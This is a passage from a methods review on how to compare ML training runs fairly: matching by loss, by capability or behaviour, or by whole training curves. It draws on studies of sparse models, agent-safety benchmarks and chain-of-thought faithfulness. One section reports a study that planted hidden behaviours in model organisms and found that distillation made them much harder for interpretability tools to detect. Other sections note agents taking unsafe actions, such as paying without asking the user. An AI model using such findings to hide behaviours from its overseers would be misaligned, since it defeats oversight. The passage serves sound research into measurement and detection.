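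Drori blames the pruning, not sparse training, and proposes repeating the comparison with a better pruning method. The two studies also differed in that Gao and colleagues replaced each removed part with its average activity, while Drori set it to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. For now, the 16-fold figure is good evidence about the circuits that pruning finds, but weaker evidence about how the full models work.

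Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time instead of pruning. For each weight, they had a language model write a short description of the contexts in which the predictions changed, then tested the description on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a description that reliably passed this test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

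This result supports the view that sparse models are easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on circuits. But the study compared sparse models with dense models of similar size, without matching them on loss. Sparsity raises loss at a fixed size, so some of the gap may exist because the sparse models had learned less.

### How to match two models by loss

The researcher first needs text that neither model trained on, and must give both models the same passages. If both runs used the same training data, a held-out part of that data is the natural choice. The loss printed during training is less suitable because each value comes from a different small batch.

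Loss per token is no guide when the tokenizers differ, because one that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions. The usual solution is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes).

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the result to bits. Suppose a passage is 1,000 bytes long. One model splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.5 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 3.0. The first model's loss is 0.90 bits per byte and the second's is 0.87, so the second predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token.

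The choice of unit can affect a study's conclusions. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) studied how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. The first version of the paper named the tokenizer and the training data as the two main influences on that relationship. The final version, which compares tokenizers in bits per byte, calls the tokenizer's effect minor.

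Two runs rarely have checkpoints with exactly the same loss. Wang and colleagues measured sharpness every 500 steps and interpolated linearly, which assumes that the values change in a straight line between neighbouring checkpoints. If one checkpoint has a loss of 3.30 and a sharpness of 5, and the next has a loss of 3.20 and a sharpness of 4, then a target loss of 3.24 lies 60% of the way between them, and the estimated sharpness is 4.4. Interpolation works for any quantity that changes smoothly, but not for an analysis that needs an actual model at the target loss, such as pruning the model to find a circuit. The researcher must then use the pair of checkpoints closest in loss, or save checkpoints more often.

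To measure how much sooner one method reaches a target loss, some researchers smooth each loss curve, find the step at which it first crosses the target, and divide one step count by the other. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image generator, uses this method to compare AdamW with a combination of Muon and AdamW. With training loss averaged over windows of 10,000 steps, the combined optimizer reached a loss of 0.41 at step 257,000 and AdamW at step 385,000, a speed-up of 1.50. The report repeats the calculation with other windows and with a lower target.

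| Averaging window | Speed-up at loss 0.41 | Speed-up at loss 0.403 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 steps | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 20,000 steps | 1.47 | 1.35 |

The combined optimizer was faster in every case, but its estimated advantage at a loss of 0.41 ranged from 37% to 50% depending only on the smoothing window. The estimate varies this much because the loss curves are nearly flat by this stage. AdamW took 932,000 steps to get from 0.41 to 0.403. At that average rate, an error of just 0.0005 in the smoothed loss moves the crossing by about 67,000 steps. Using the first crossing adds further distortion, because a chance dip below the target counts as reaching it. A wider window smooths out more of these dips but blurs the moment of crossing.

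Each optimizer was also run only once, so the table doesn't show how much the speed-up would vary with the random seed. The loss in these runs is the error in removing noise from training images, which differs from held-out loss on text, but flat curves cause the same difficulty for text. Measuring the loss of saved checkpoints on a large held-out text reduces noise in the measurement, and reporting several target losses shows whether the result depends on the one chosen.

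### When the training data differ

Two models can have equal loss on one text and unequal loss on another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined when this happens, using over 6,000 checkpoints. They trained models of about 420 million parameters with either the Llama architecture, which is a transformer like most current language models, or Mamba, which is not. They also included public models from other developers. For each setup, they plotted the checkpoints' loss on one text against their loss on other texts, or on the correct answers to test questions.

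In nearly every setup, the checkpoints followed a curve of the form

L₂ ≈ K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two texts, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that this kind of model could reach on them after training on its particular data, and K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. The fit was poorer for some checkpoints from early in training.

The team then changed one part of the training setup at a time. If the new models fell on the old curve, the change had affected how quickly they learned but not how loss on one text translated into loss on the other. If they fell on a new curve, models with equal loss on the first text had unequal loss on the second. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Changing the model's size, the optimizer settings or the length of text it could process at once made little or no difference, and even switching the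 architecture from Llama to Mamba moved the curve only slightly.

When the curve is shifted, a model can have a lower loss than another on web text but a higher loss on a test. Suppose that the loss on a science test is always 0.5 above the loss on web text for models trained on encyclopaedia articles, and 0.9 above it for models trained on fiction. If one model of each kind has a loss of 3.0 on web text, their test losses are 3.5 and 3.9. If the fiction model then trains until its loss on web text is 2.8, its test loss is 3.7, which is still higher than the encyclopaedia model's 3.5.

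The results support matching by loss when both runs use the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform similarly on tests, even if the rest of their training differed. They measure performance by loss on the correct answers, not by accuracy. Mamba never did better than chance on one set of hard science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve. Matching losses also do not show that the models work alike internally, a question the team leaves open.

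There are known exceptions even with the same data. A group of public models showed a different relationship between loss and ability from the team's own models, possibly because the public models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. The team also cites earlier work in which researchers grew a model during training by adding layers copied from a smaller version, which changed how accurately it answered at a given loss. A researcher testing an unusual training method should therefore check for such a shift before assuming that equal loss means equal ability.

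If the method under study changes the training data, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues that added documents about well-behaved AI systems, the choice of held-out text partly decides which checkpoints match. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the loss on several texts. The choice matters little if the models match on all of them. If they match on only some, no pair of checkpoints has equal loss in general, and the researcher has to say which text the comparison uses and why.

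### When the training objectives differ

Losses are comparable only if they measure the same kind of error. A loss of 0.41 in the image generator is an average squared error, so it can't be compared with a loss of 0.41 on text. Even the losses of two image generators may not be comparable. Their developers choose how often training uses heavily or lightly noisy images, and if the error depends on the amount of noise, the same model will have a different average error under a different choice. The MOSS-Image developers kept this choice the same for both optimizers.

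Similar problems arise within a single study. Daniels and colleagues left the labels out of their loss, so a model also trained to predict the labels would have a different average loss even if it predicted everything else equally well. Gao and colleagues trained some of their sparse models alongside a dense model and penalised differences between the two models' internal activity. Those runs minimise prediction error plus the penalties, and only the prediction error is comparable with an ordinary model's loss.

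In these cases, the researcher can ignore the training loss and measure both models' prediction error on the same held-out text. This works less well when training aims at something other than predicting text. A model that has learned to solve maths problems through reinforcement learning may predict ordinary web pages no better than before, or slightly worse. Supervised fine-tuning does lower a prediction loss, but only on text that resembles its example answers. Two fine-tuned models with equal loss on web text can therefore be at very different stages of learning the task they were trained for.

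## The case for matching by capability or behaviour

When fine-tuning teaches a model a skill or a habit, the most direct way to pair two models is to measure that skill or habit and choose checkpoints where it is equally strong. Advocates of this approach argue that many safety and interpretability measures change with a model's ability or with the strength of a behaviour. For example, an agent that does less harm than another may just be worse at carrying out tasks. Researchers who don't match models on ability or behaviour can end up measuring differences in these by accident.

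Studies that compare RL with SFT at equal task scores use this rule, as do studies of planted behaviours. One of the planted-behaviour studies describes the matching in detail.

### Three planted behaviours and seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 model organisms to study how the training method affects detection. They started from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, and gave each organism one of three harmless behaviours. Some gave false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F. Others favoured Italian dishes when a user asked about food, and the rest brought up submarines whenever the subject was military.

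Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model. They use three kinds of data, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Transcript training uses example conversations that show the behaviour. Document training uses articles, advertisements and similar texts that express it indirectly. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the answer with the behaviour more likely than the one without it. The seventh method, which the team calls integrated, repeats the model's original preference training with the behaviour worked into less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted behaviour.

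The team measured how often each model showed its behaviour by giving it 435 prompts on the relevant subject and having another language model judge the answers. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data on one set of prompts, then measured the rates again on a second set. Almost every model's rate was within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's. The table shows the OLMo models with false beliefs about baking.

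| Training method | Behaviour rate | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 30.6% | 378,301 |
| Preference training, mixed data | 29.7% | 13,504 |
| Preference training | 28.5% | 2,688 |
| Transcript training, mixed data | 29.0% | 6,720 |
| Transcript training | 30.6% | 3,584 |
| Document training, mixed data | 24.4% | 1,440 |
| Document training | 23.4% | 960 |

The two document-trained models are the exceptions to the 6-point tolerance. The models' amounts of training differ far more than their rates. The integrated model trained on almost 400 times as many examples as the model in the last row, although only about 9,000 of them contained a false baking fact. Matching by step would probably have compared a model that had firmly learned the behaviour with one that had barely begun to learn it.

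The team then tried four ways of reading the behaviour from the models' internal activity. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. The oracle described each model's activity on text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and an AI investigator tried to guess the behaviour from these descriptions without being told what it was.

The integrated models were almost always the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles, but the ranking of the other methods changed between behaviours. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had found to hide a behaviour, clearly lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Submarine models trained on newly generated conversations were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted existing ones.

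The biggest drop came from distillation, in which a student model learns from answers written by a trained teacher model. The team trained 96 students, each starting from a different base model than its teacher. They matched most students to their teachers by choosing a learning rate and stopping point at which the student's rate of the behaviour was within one standard error of the teacher's. Guesses made with activation oracles were right 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. For students of preference-trained teachers, they were right only 5.6% of the time. The team suggests that unnatural training text leaves traces that make a behaviour easy to find, and that students lack these traces because they learn only from their teacher's ordinary answers.

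Because the behaviour rates were similar, the differences are unlikely to come mainly from some models showing their behaviour more often. Chance in the order of the training data is also unlikely to explain them, since retraining the baking models with two other orders changed little. But the team can't tell how much the matching itself mattered, because they trained each behaviour at only one target rate and so could not test how readability changes with the rate. Behaviours with higher rates tended to be easier to read, but this compares different behaviours, so something other than the rate could explain it.

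For the rarer behaviours, the match was looser than it sounds. The OLMo models that favoured Italian food showed the preference in 9.2% to 14.5% of their answers, and the original model already showed it in 3.0%. Training had therefore raised the rate nearly twice as much in one model as in another, although measurement noise could account for some of that gap.

Models with equal rates on one set of prompts can also behave differently on other prompts. The document-trained OLMo submarine models met the target rate, but an investigator who read only their answers to unrelated prompts could often guess the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues left these models out of the main results. They acknowledge that smaller differences of this kind remain in the other models, and suggest that future studies match more than one aspect of behaviour.

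### Harmless because unable to act

Ability can distort a safety score, just as the strength of a behaviour can distort a detection score. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate a phone for a user. They collected 700 moments from real app sessions when the next action could do harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app requires a paid subscription. The agent can ask the user before paying (safe), subscribe (unsafe), or do something irrelevant, such as leaving the page.

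These outcomes give two possible safety scores:

- harmlessness = safe + no relevant action
- conditional safety = safe / (safe + unsafe)

Harmlessness is the share of moments when the agent did nothing unsafe. Conditional safety counts only the moments when the agent did something relevant. The table shows both as percentages for four of the eight agents, on the 684 moments in the main analysis.

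| Agent | Success on ordinary tasks | Safe | Unsafe | No relevant action | Harmlessness | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM looks slightly more harmless than Gemini, but mostly because it rarely did anything relevant. One in three of its relevant actions was unsafe, compared with about one in seven of Gemini's.

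Across the eight agents, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with the share of moments at which an agent took any relevant action, safe or unsafe. It correlated at only 0.239 with conditional safety, the share of those actions that were safe. The plain rate of safe actions is the product of the two, so it depends on ability as well as judgment. Its correlation with ordinary success, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.62. With only eight agents, these figures are rough.

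Harmlessness has almost no correlation with ordinary success (about −0.01 from the same rates), even though inability inflates harmlessness scores. The least able and most able agents both score about 90%, for opposite reasons. A researcher who looks only for a correlation between safety and capability could therefore miss the confound.

Tang and colleagues also deliberately made the agents less capable by removing the screenshots from 200 of the moments. The average share with no relevant action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Harmlessness therefore rose from 87% to about 96%, though the agents had become no more careful.

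The same thing could happen between two training runs. If one method produces a less capable agent after the same number of steps, that agent may do less harm because it lacks skill. Pairing checkpoints with equal success on ordinary phone tasks makes this explanation much less likely. When no such pair exists, conditional safety is a partial substitute, but it compares agents on different moments. AutoGLM's 66.7% comes from fewer than 200 of the 684 moments, and those may have been the easier ones.

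### Why a general correction for capability is risky

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that capability does not always shift safety scores in the same direction by the same amount. If it did, researchers could correct for it with a formula instead of matching models. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

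They also tested how often the models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and repeated this test on two more groups of models. A positive correlation in the table means more capable models behaved more safely.

| Group | Number of models | Rank correlation of capability with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 21 | −0.44 |
| First added group | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second added group | 13 | +0.01 |
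| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

A correction based on the original models would have gone in the wrong direction for the first added group. Chance may explain much of the change, since the groups are small and the uncertainty interval for the difference between the original and combined figures includes zero. The team also got a misleading result from a small group when comparing two of the benchmarks. These seemed to trade off against each other in the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

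A benchmark's scoring method also affects how closely its scores track capability. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71, while accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at 0.16. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe, just as a refusal does. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of 18 models and the second-worst score on GPQA.

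A researcher comparing two training methods would therefore do better to match the two models directly than to borrow a correction from other models.

### Accuracy in tests of written reasoning

Capability had already confounded a well-known measure of the faithfulness of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed asking each question with and without written reasoning and counting how often the answer stays the same. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably did not need the reasoning and may have made it up to fit the answer.

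Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied this measure to multiple-choice questions with three families of open models. Some of the weakest models looked very unfaithful, but largely because they kept choosing the same letter whatever the question. To allow for this habit, the team shuffled the answer options and calculated

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling).

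The score from this formula depends on the model's accuracy. With four options, a model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1, and a model that guesses at random scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. A model that answers every question correctly, with or without reasoning, picks a different letter whenever the correct answer moves, so it gets the worst score, 1/0.25 = 4, however faithful its reasoning is.

In the experiments, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score but only 2.5% in the original score. This is probably because weak models that favoured one answer letter and strong models that did not need the reasoning both scored high on the original. As with the phone agents' harmlessness, the low correlation hid the problem.

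Later measures of unfaithfulness are also hard to separate from accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with human judgments of which explanations were unfaithful. Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful explanations at least as well as every purpose-built metric, scoring 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only a language model prompted as a judge did better, at 0.782. The check worked this well because 69% of the unfaithful explanations accompanied wrong answers.

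These human judges would therefore tend to rate the less accurate of two models as less faithful, while it would tend to look more faithful by the normalised score. Matching the models on accuracy reduces both distortions. Researchers can also compare the models only on questions that both answer correctly, where Angdembay and colleagues found that automatic measures work better.

### Choosing a task and a threshold

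The choice of task can greatly change when a run reaches its target score. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested the same facts in different formats throughout training. The model became competent at completing a sentence with the right fact by step 70,000, at multiple-choice questions by step 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice by step 868,000. Two runs could match on sentence completion and still differ widely on the negated questions.

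The most useful task for matching runs is one that measures the ability most likely to distort the result. In a comparison of phone agents' safety, that means ordinary phone tasks rather than trivia. Researchers should choose the task before they see the results.

The target score must also lie in a range where the task separates better models from worse ones. At the low end, models may all be guessing. Du and colleagues found that models stayed at chance on exam questions until their loss fell far enough. At the high end, models may all have reached the maximum. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request when the team used one well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. Those 11 models scored the same but may have differed in how well they resist jailbreaks. When the team averaged scores over three jailbreaks, no model was at the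 maximum, and the correlation with AgentHarm scores, after adjustment for capability, rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

A capability threshold is of little use if a model can pass it without having the capability. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690 and outscores five of the 21 models tested, even though all five can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records avoids this problem, because a model that always gives the same label scores 0.5.

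Even a close match can depend on the prompt. With their standard instructions, Tang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro took no relevant action at 30.0% of moments and Seed 2.0 Pro at 29.5%. When they told the agents they could act without asking again if the user had already given enough authorisation, the figures rose to 46.5% and 34.5%, 12 points apart. Scoring rules can also affect whether agents match. On ordinary phone tasks, the team accepted clicks farther from the target for Claude than for the other agents, because Claude's coordinates were consistently off.

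Finally, the researcher has to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as matched. In the model organism study, a behaviour rate near 30% had a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the measured rates of two models with the same true rate would differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time. More test prompts allow a tighter tolerance. Searching many checkpoints for the closest score can also select one that matches partly by chance and would match less well on a retest, an effect called regression to the mean.

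### Models that have prepared for the test

A model can also score well because its training data resembled the test. If only one of two runs included thousands of exam-style questions, matching by exam score could pair a model from that run with a more capable model from the other.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) dealt with this by giving every model the same preparation. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it, and did so for all 1,464 combinations of 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each combination, they trained for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions.

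Preparation made the benchmarks agree much more often about which models were better. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks on average put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A capability match made after equal preparation should therefore depend less on which benchmark the researcher chooses.

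Rankings by loss on recent text agreed moderately with benchmark rankings before preparation (tau = 0.48) and more closely afterwards (tau = 0.74). For models without instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests), loss before preparation predicted the benchmark ranking after it, with a tau of 0.78. Matching these models by loss should therefore often produce similar pairs to matching them by capability measured after preparation. For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51, so loss is a poorer substitute for that capability measure.

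Train-before-test adds compute to evaluation, many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The method also measures what a model could do after fine-tuning, which may differ from what it does now. In a comparison of training methods, the extra fine-tuning could even erase the property being studied. To avoid this, researchers can fine-tune copies of the checkpoints, use the copies' scores to choose which checkpoints to compare, and measure the property on the originals. But if the property is an agent's present safety, an ability that appears only after more training may be the wrong one to match, and the agent's current success on ordinary tasks is the better guide.

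### When one method never reaches the threshold

Matching by capability or behaviour works only if both methods can reach the chosen level. Szablewski and colleagues tried to produce the same behaviours by training models and by putting instructions in the prompt. Five of the six prompted models came within 2.8 points of the corresponding integrated model on the test prompts. The sixth, a Gemma model told to mention submarines, reached only 62.5%, while the integrated version reached 77.5%. Prompted models also showed their behaviours in up to 12.5% of answers to unrelated prompts, so a stronger instruction might have closed the gap only by making the behaviour more frequent in those answers too.

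The problem was more extreme in the phone study. On 102 of the harder moments, AutoGLM never took a relevant action, so its conditional safety was 0/0 and matching could not show how safely it chooses.

If researchers lower the threshold to a level that both methods reach, their result may not hold for stronger forms of the behaviour. Suppose one method raises the behaviour to 80% while another levels off at 40%. Matching at 40% compares a model from partway through the first run with the best model the second can produce. More training helps only if the weaker method is still improving. Changing its data or settings may also help, but then the researchers are testing a different recipe.

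When one method cannot teach the behaviour beyond 40%, the researcher can compare the two methods at the highest level both reach, and separately report the highest level each one reached. Leaving out the weaker method would hide its limit, which may matter more to a developer than any difference between the methods when both have taught the behaviour equally strongly.

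## The case for comparing whole training curves

Advocates of comparing whole curves think a study should not base its conclusion on a single pair of checkpoints. In the invented example, one checkpoint from run B gave three different results depending on which checkpoint from run A it was compared with, and a reader who saw only one of those comparisons could not have known about the other results. Measuring the property of interest at many checkpoints of each run reveals all three results and shows whether a difference grows, shrinks or reverses during training.

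Researchers compare curves in three main ways. They plot the property against several measures of progress, compare the parameters of a formula fitted to each curve, or compare the best results each method reaches over many settings.

### One property, three axes

For the first method, the researcher measures the property at perhaps 20 checkpoints of each run and records the step, held-out loss and task score at each one. The researcher then plots the property against each of these three and looks for a plot where the two runs fall on a single curve.

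In the invented example, the probe score after t thousand steps is 2t in run A and 3t in run B, so run B is ahead when the curves are plotted against steps. At loss L, the score is 18/(L − 2)² in run A and 13.5/(L − 2)² in run B, so run A is ahead when they are plotted against loss. The curves coincide when plotted against the task score, because run B improves 1.5 times as fast as run A on both the task and the probe.

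If two runs' curves coincide when plotted against one axis, that axis accounts for the difference between the runs. Here, you can predict a model's probe score from its task score without knowing which optimizer trained it. If the curves differ on every axis, the training method has an effect that none of the axes accounts for.

Coinciding curves are weaker evidence than they look, because they may coincide only over the range measured. Two curves look like one near a point where they cross, or once both have levelled off. Coinciding curves also don't prove cause, since an optimizer that happened to speed up grammar and question answering by the same factor would produce the same plot even if neither skill depended on the other. A better test is to change the task score another way, such as by training a larger model, and check whether the probe score still follows the same curve. Du et al.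 and Mayilvahanan et al. did this for loss by varying model size.

Separation between curves can also mislead. Suppose a model's factual knowledge depends on both its loss and the number of documents it was trained on. The curves for two runs could then separate when knowledge is plotted against either measure alone, even though the two measures together explain the whole difference. Fitting knowledge to both measures at once would reveal this.

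The choice of axis can change which training setup looks better. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) started with a 180-million-parameter English model and made 572-million-parameter models for twelve other languages. One setup enlarged the model, then trained it on more English and then on the new language. Another used the same text but trained the small model on the extra English first and enlarged it just before the new language. At equal data, enlarging early was better for most of the languages with plenty of text. At equal compute, enlarging late was more efficient for those languages, because the extra English had gone through a model less than a third of the size.

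### Fitting a curve to each run

A fitted formula reduces a whole run to a few numbers, which researchers can then compare. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for RL recipes that train a model to solve maths problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate, the share of answers that were correct, on 1,000 held-out problems. They left out the earliest part of training and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest:

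R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R(C) is the pass rate after compute C and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The formula separates how fast a recipe learns from its performance ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), and the second has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads 35% to 30%. They tie at 45% after 5,000, and the second leads 51% to 47% after 10,000.

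Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a comparison early in training would have favoured the wrong setting. To judge which differences in the ceiling were real, they ran one recipe three times and used the variation, about 0.02 either way, as their margin of error. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond that margin. But when they removed one component at a time from their final recipe, most variants had similar ceilings, so they refitted the curves with the same ceiling for every variant and compared only the steepness.

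The fits predicted later training well. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 16,000, and in the longest run a curve fitted to the first 50,000 matched the results up to 100,000. But these tests only doubled the compute, and a different formula might have passed them too. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most RL runs stop long before the S-curve levels off, and some researchers instead fit a formula in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both formulas fit that study's data with an average R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), but the logarithmic formula has no ceiling. A comparison of ceilings is therefore convincing only if the runs have clearly begun to level off.

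### Tracing the frontier over many settings

A method may look bad because the researcher chose a poor model size or learning rate for it. The frontier method reduces this risk by trying many settings:

1. Train each method with many combinations of settings.
2. Plot every result, for example with compute on one axis and error on the other.
3. Discard every result that another setting of the same method beats on one axis and at least equals on the other.
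4. Compare the methods by the points that remain, called the frontier.

The axes can also be two results that trade off against each other, as in fine-tuning studies that plot scores on the new task against performance on old abilities for SFT and RL.

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. They used 15 model configurations and up to 11 amounts of data, from 1.28 million to about 3 billion image-caption pairs. For each method, they found the frontier, which is the lowest error at each level of compute, and fitted a falling curve to those points.

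CLIP made fewer errors than MaMMUT at low compute and more at high compute, with the curves crossing between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. They crossed in that range on three training datasets and for both image classification and image retrieval. On a third task, outlining the objects in an image after fine-tuning, they crossed at about 10¹⁸ operations. A comparison at a single compute scale could have favored either model or shown a tie, depending on the scale.

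The team also used the curves to predict ImageNet classification accuracy for two models trained on 12.8 billion pairs, about four times as many as in the longest runs used to produce the curves.

| Model | Predicted accuracy (95% interval) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.6% (78.8–80.4) | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT | 82.0% (81.5–82.6) | 80.3% |

MaMMUT did win, but by 1.1 points instead of the predicted 2.4, and its accuracy fell outside the interval. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data. These two models trained on the same 1.4 billion pairs about nine times, while the fitted curves came from runs with little repetition. The interval covered uncertainty in the fit, but not a change in training conditions.

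A frontier shows only the best results, so a method with more attempts has more chances of a lucky one. For a fair comparison, both methods need the same number of attempts and a similar range of settings.

### Efficiency ratios that change with the level

Researchers often summarise two curves by saying that one method is, for example, twice as efficient as another. That is true at every level only if the curves have the same slope on a logarithmic plot. The curves for the invented runs A and B have the same slope, so run B needs half as many steps as run A to reach any given loss.

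Now suppose two other methods, one old and one new, reduce the loss at different rates. After compute C, the loss above its floor (the part that training can remove) is 8/C^(1/3) for the old method and 8/C^(1/2) for the new one. Solving for C gives the compute each method needs to reach a given level.

| Loss above the floor | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
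| 2 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 512 | 64 | 8 |

"Twice as efficient" is correct only in the first row. In general, if the loss above the floor falls as a/C^α for one method and b/C^β for the other, the ratio at level ℓ is

(a/ℓ)^(1/α) ÷ (b/ℓ)^(1/β),

and ℓ cancels out only when α = β.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the compute ratio between transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, changes with the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.7. The fitted exponents, 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, predict nearly the same growth. The two losses are 3.4 and 2.5 above a floor of 1.9, which gives (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or about 3.6. In the same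 study, the optimizer AdamW and the older SGD had nearly parallel curves, so a single ratio of about 1.7 in favour of AdamW is a fair summary of their difference.

Extending diverging curves is risky. The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2023, which were tens of thousands of times larger than in their experiments. They estimated that the changes in method they considered had together made training 3,360 times as efficient as with LSTMs. When they made the gap between the curves' exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the curves fixed at a measured compute level, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

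Efficiency ratios also depend on the baseline. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as developers train them with more compute, but it stays at about twofold relative to ordinary transformers. Anyone reporting an efficiency ratio should therefore state both the level and the baseline.

### Curves that collapse after rescaling

Sometimes curves that look different have the same shape. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models of several sizes, each for roughly the length that makes the best use of compute. They then rescaled each loss curve:

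rescaled loss at fraction x of the run = (loss at x − floor) / (final loss − floor).

The curves for different sizes overlapped almost exactly, which the team calls collapse. With learning-rate decay, the remaining differences late in training were smaller than the usual variation between random seeds. They can be this small because a run whose loss is slightly low by chance near the end tends to finish low too, so dividing each run's loss curve by its final loss removes much of the random variation.

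All the curves must meet at x = 1, because each has been divided by its own final value, so agreement close to the end means little. The cases where collapse fails are more informative. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size instead of adjusting it. The smaller models' rescaled curves no longer matched, but their final losses were virtually the same as with the adjusted rates, so comparing only the final checkpoints would have missed the problem.

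Collapse shows that runs follow the same course, but not that they are equally fast or equally good. If the invented runs A and B both stop at step 36,000, they have the same rescaled loss, 1/√x, although run B learns twice as fast and ends with a lower loss. The calculation doesn't use their probe scores. The method also depends on estimating the floor well and training each model for a suitable length. The largest language-style models in the study had only about 80 million parameters. The method is therefore most useful for checking whether a recipe has been scaled up properly, and less useful for comparing what two models have learned.

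### Noise from one checkpoint to the next

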